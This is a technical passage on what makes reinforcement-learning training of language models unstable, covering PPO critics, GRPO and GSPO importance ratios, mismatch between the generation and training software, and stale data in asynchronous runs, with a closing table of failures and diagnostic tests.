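With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, which suggests that the improvement step caused the first collapse. PPO clips the ratio of new to old token probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent before clipping, while one at 50 per cent can rise to 60 per cent. DPPO sets the same limit on the absolute change for both tokens.

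Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 let the critic's errors affect the advantages, and training became unstable again. The critic predicted values outside the possible range, much as in soft divergence, and restricting its output fixed this. Training the critic on observed rewards made learning steadier and faster.

Explained variance, a common measure of accuracy, was misleading here. It quickly approached its maximum of 1 when the targets contained the critic's own predictions, even though the critic did not predict the actual rewards as well as this suggested. The Bellman error has the same weakness.

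### Importance ratios in GRPO and GSPO

GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a ratio based on a single sampled token cannot correct for the difference between two policies and only adds noise, which accumulates in long answers. They blame these ratios for training collapses of large models at Alibaba's Qwen team, which often could not be reversed even by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

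Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

The exponent makes this the geometric mean of the token ratios. The limits are therefore narrow, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. The upper limit still allows the total probability of a 1,000-token answer to rise by 49 per cent.

The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In a model with 48 layers, one update changed about 10 per cent of the experts used for the same answer, so token probabilities could jump. GRPO needed Routing Replay, which reuses the earlier choice of experts during training. GSPO trained stably without it and reached higher scores with the same computing power, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

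GSPO's benefit may come from the clipping rather than the new ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The noise argument is also incomplete, because a weight based on one sample can be correct on average.

The Qwen team itself returned to token ratios in a later paper. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, treat them as an approximation to the ratio for the whole answer. If each token ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, then

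$$\prod_t (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With $\delta_t = 0.001$, they are 2.7 and 2. The approximation is therefore accurate for long answers only if the two policies are very close or the deviations cancel out.

The paper also splits each ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

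Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability according to the software that generated the answer, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training software computes from the same weights. The first factor measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures how stale the data are.

The researchers tested both on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They generated answers with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, training was stable with the correction for mismatch and collapsed quickly without it. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay.

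### Mismatch between generating and training software

Developers use separate programs for generating text and training the model because each is optimised for its own task. The programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same weights can produce slightly different probabilities for the same token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. The experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so it had no critic or stale data. The training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with a standard generator, but rose to 0.753 with VeXact.

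In GRPO runs with a smaller model, VeXact kept the reward at about 0.93. The reward eventually fell almost to zero when the training program recomputed the old probabilities, and to about 0.4 when it took them from the standard generator. In an additional test using the generator's probabilities, the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens moved in the wrong direction for their advantage during the first ten updates. Common estimates of the KL divergence are not a reliable warning, because they stayed near normal in the recomputing run even as the reward began to fall.

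A mismatch between the training program and the generator can change a policy even when the reward favours neither choice. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.5 in the training program but 0.6 in the generator. Every answer earns a reward of 1. The gradient for the first token's score is 0.5 when the generator picks that token and −0.5 otherwise, which averages to 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Training therefore makes the first token more likely, although both tokens are equally good. Because the programs share their weights, the generator's probability rises too, and the drift can continue.

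*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) points out that subtracting the group average does not remove this drift, because the advantages then average to zero over whole answers but not at each point within them. Its remedy is to subtract the average gradient under the generator's own probabilities, which is exactly 0.1 in the example.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch grows together with gradient noise during training, rather than being a fixed numerical fault. It reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer kept training stable. This is compatible with the VeXact experiments, which show that mismatch can be necessary for a collapse. The learning rate may determine whether a small mismatch grows large enough to cause one.

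### Stale data

Long answers take time to generate, so many systems continue training while older copies of the model are still generating them. *GAC* (2026) varied only this delay. Training was stable without a delay, but with delays of 8, 16 and 32 updates it collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates, respectively.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the generating model. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, they found two approximate rules:

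$$S\eta \approx c_1 \text{ at the limit of stability}, \qquad t\,\eta \approx c_2 \text{ when an unstable run collapses}$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates before the collapse, and the constants depend on the model and the setup. Refreshing the generator a quarter as often requires a learning rate about a quarter as large. If a run collapses after 400 updates, halving the learning rate either makes it stable or delays the collapse to about 800 updates.

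Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback. Stale data bias the update, and if the bias reinforces the policy's recent movement, the policy keeps drifting in the same direction. In their model, the delay stops affecting the time to collapse once the drift reaches full speed. That may be why the collapse times in *GAC* differ more between delays of 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32.

### What changes without a critic

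Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs with the same objective for the actor. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between its average gradient and the true one, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much single estimates vary. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected similarity is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a group average gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 answers, the similarities are 0.57 for the critic and 0.30 for the group average, so the critic is better. With 10,000 answers, they are 0.80 and 0.95, so the group average is better, because larger batches reduce noise but cannot correct the critic's bias. The two methods are equal at 1,500 answers.

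The results mostly followed this pattern. On tasks where a language model operates a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 answers, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 answers matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute, although each setting had only one training run. On simulated robots, longer episodes made GRPO's gradients noisier, and it caught up with PPO later.

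One intermediate design, *SPPO* (2026), samples one answer per prompt and trains a critic that predicts only one value for each prompt. With a small model, it scored an average of 48.06, compared with 47.08 for GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

Removing the critic therefore removes its bias but not the instability caused by stale data or mismatched software. It can also make stale data more likely, because GRPO often needs larger batches and developers commonly split a large batch into several updates, so the later updates use answers from an older policy. None of these experiments varied both the critic and the software mismatch, so it is unclear whether a critic makes a mismatch more or less harmful.

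### Which collapses the loop analysis predicts

Judged in hindsight, the analysis of evaluation and improvement would have predicted some of these failures, but not all.

| Failure | Predicted by the loop analysis? | Test for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's answers become shorter | yes, improvement follows the critic's initial errors | compare the critic with observed rewards before the policy's first update |
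| DPPO becomes unstable at λ = 0.99 | yes, bootstrapped errors enter the advantages | set λ to 1, then limit the critic's output |
| values too flat within an answer | partly, the frozen-policy test finds the error, but the loop does not cause it | sample several continuations from the same partial answer |
| collapse with stale data | partly, it predicts harm from delay and large steps, but not the constant product Sη | generate every batch with the latest weights |
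| sudden changes of experts | no, the cause is the model's architecture | replay the earlier choice of experts |
| mismatched software | no, the cause is numerical | compare both programs' probabilities before any update |

A mismatch between the generation and training programs is easy to mistake for a failure of the loop, because it also makes the data off-policy. An experimenter should check for it first by having both programs compute the probabilities of the same tokens with the same weights. Any difference between the results cannot come from learning. If the programs agree, the next run should update the generator's weights after every training update and use each batch only once. A collapse that persists is a better candidate for the tests of the critic and the policy.
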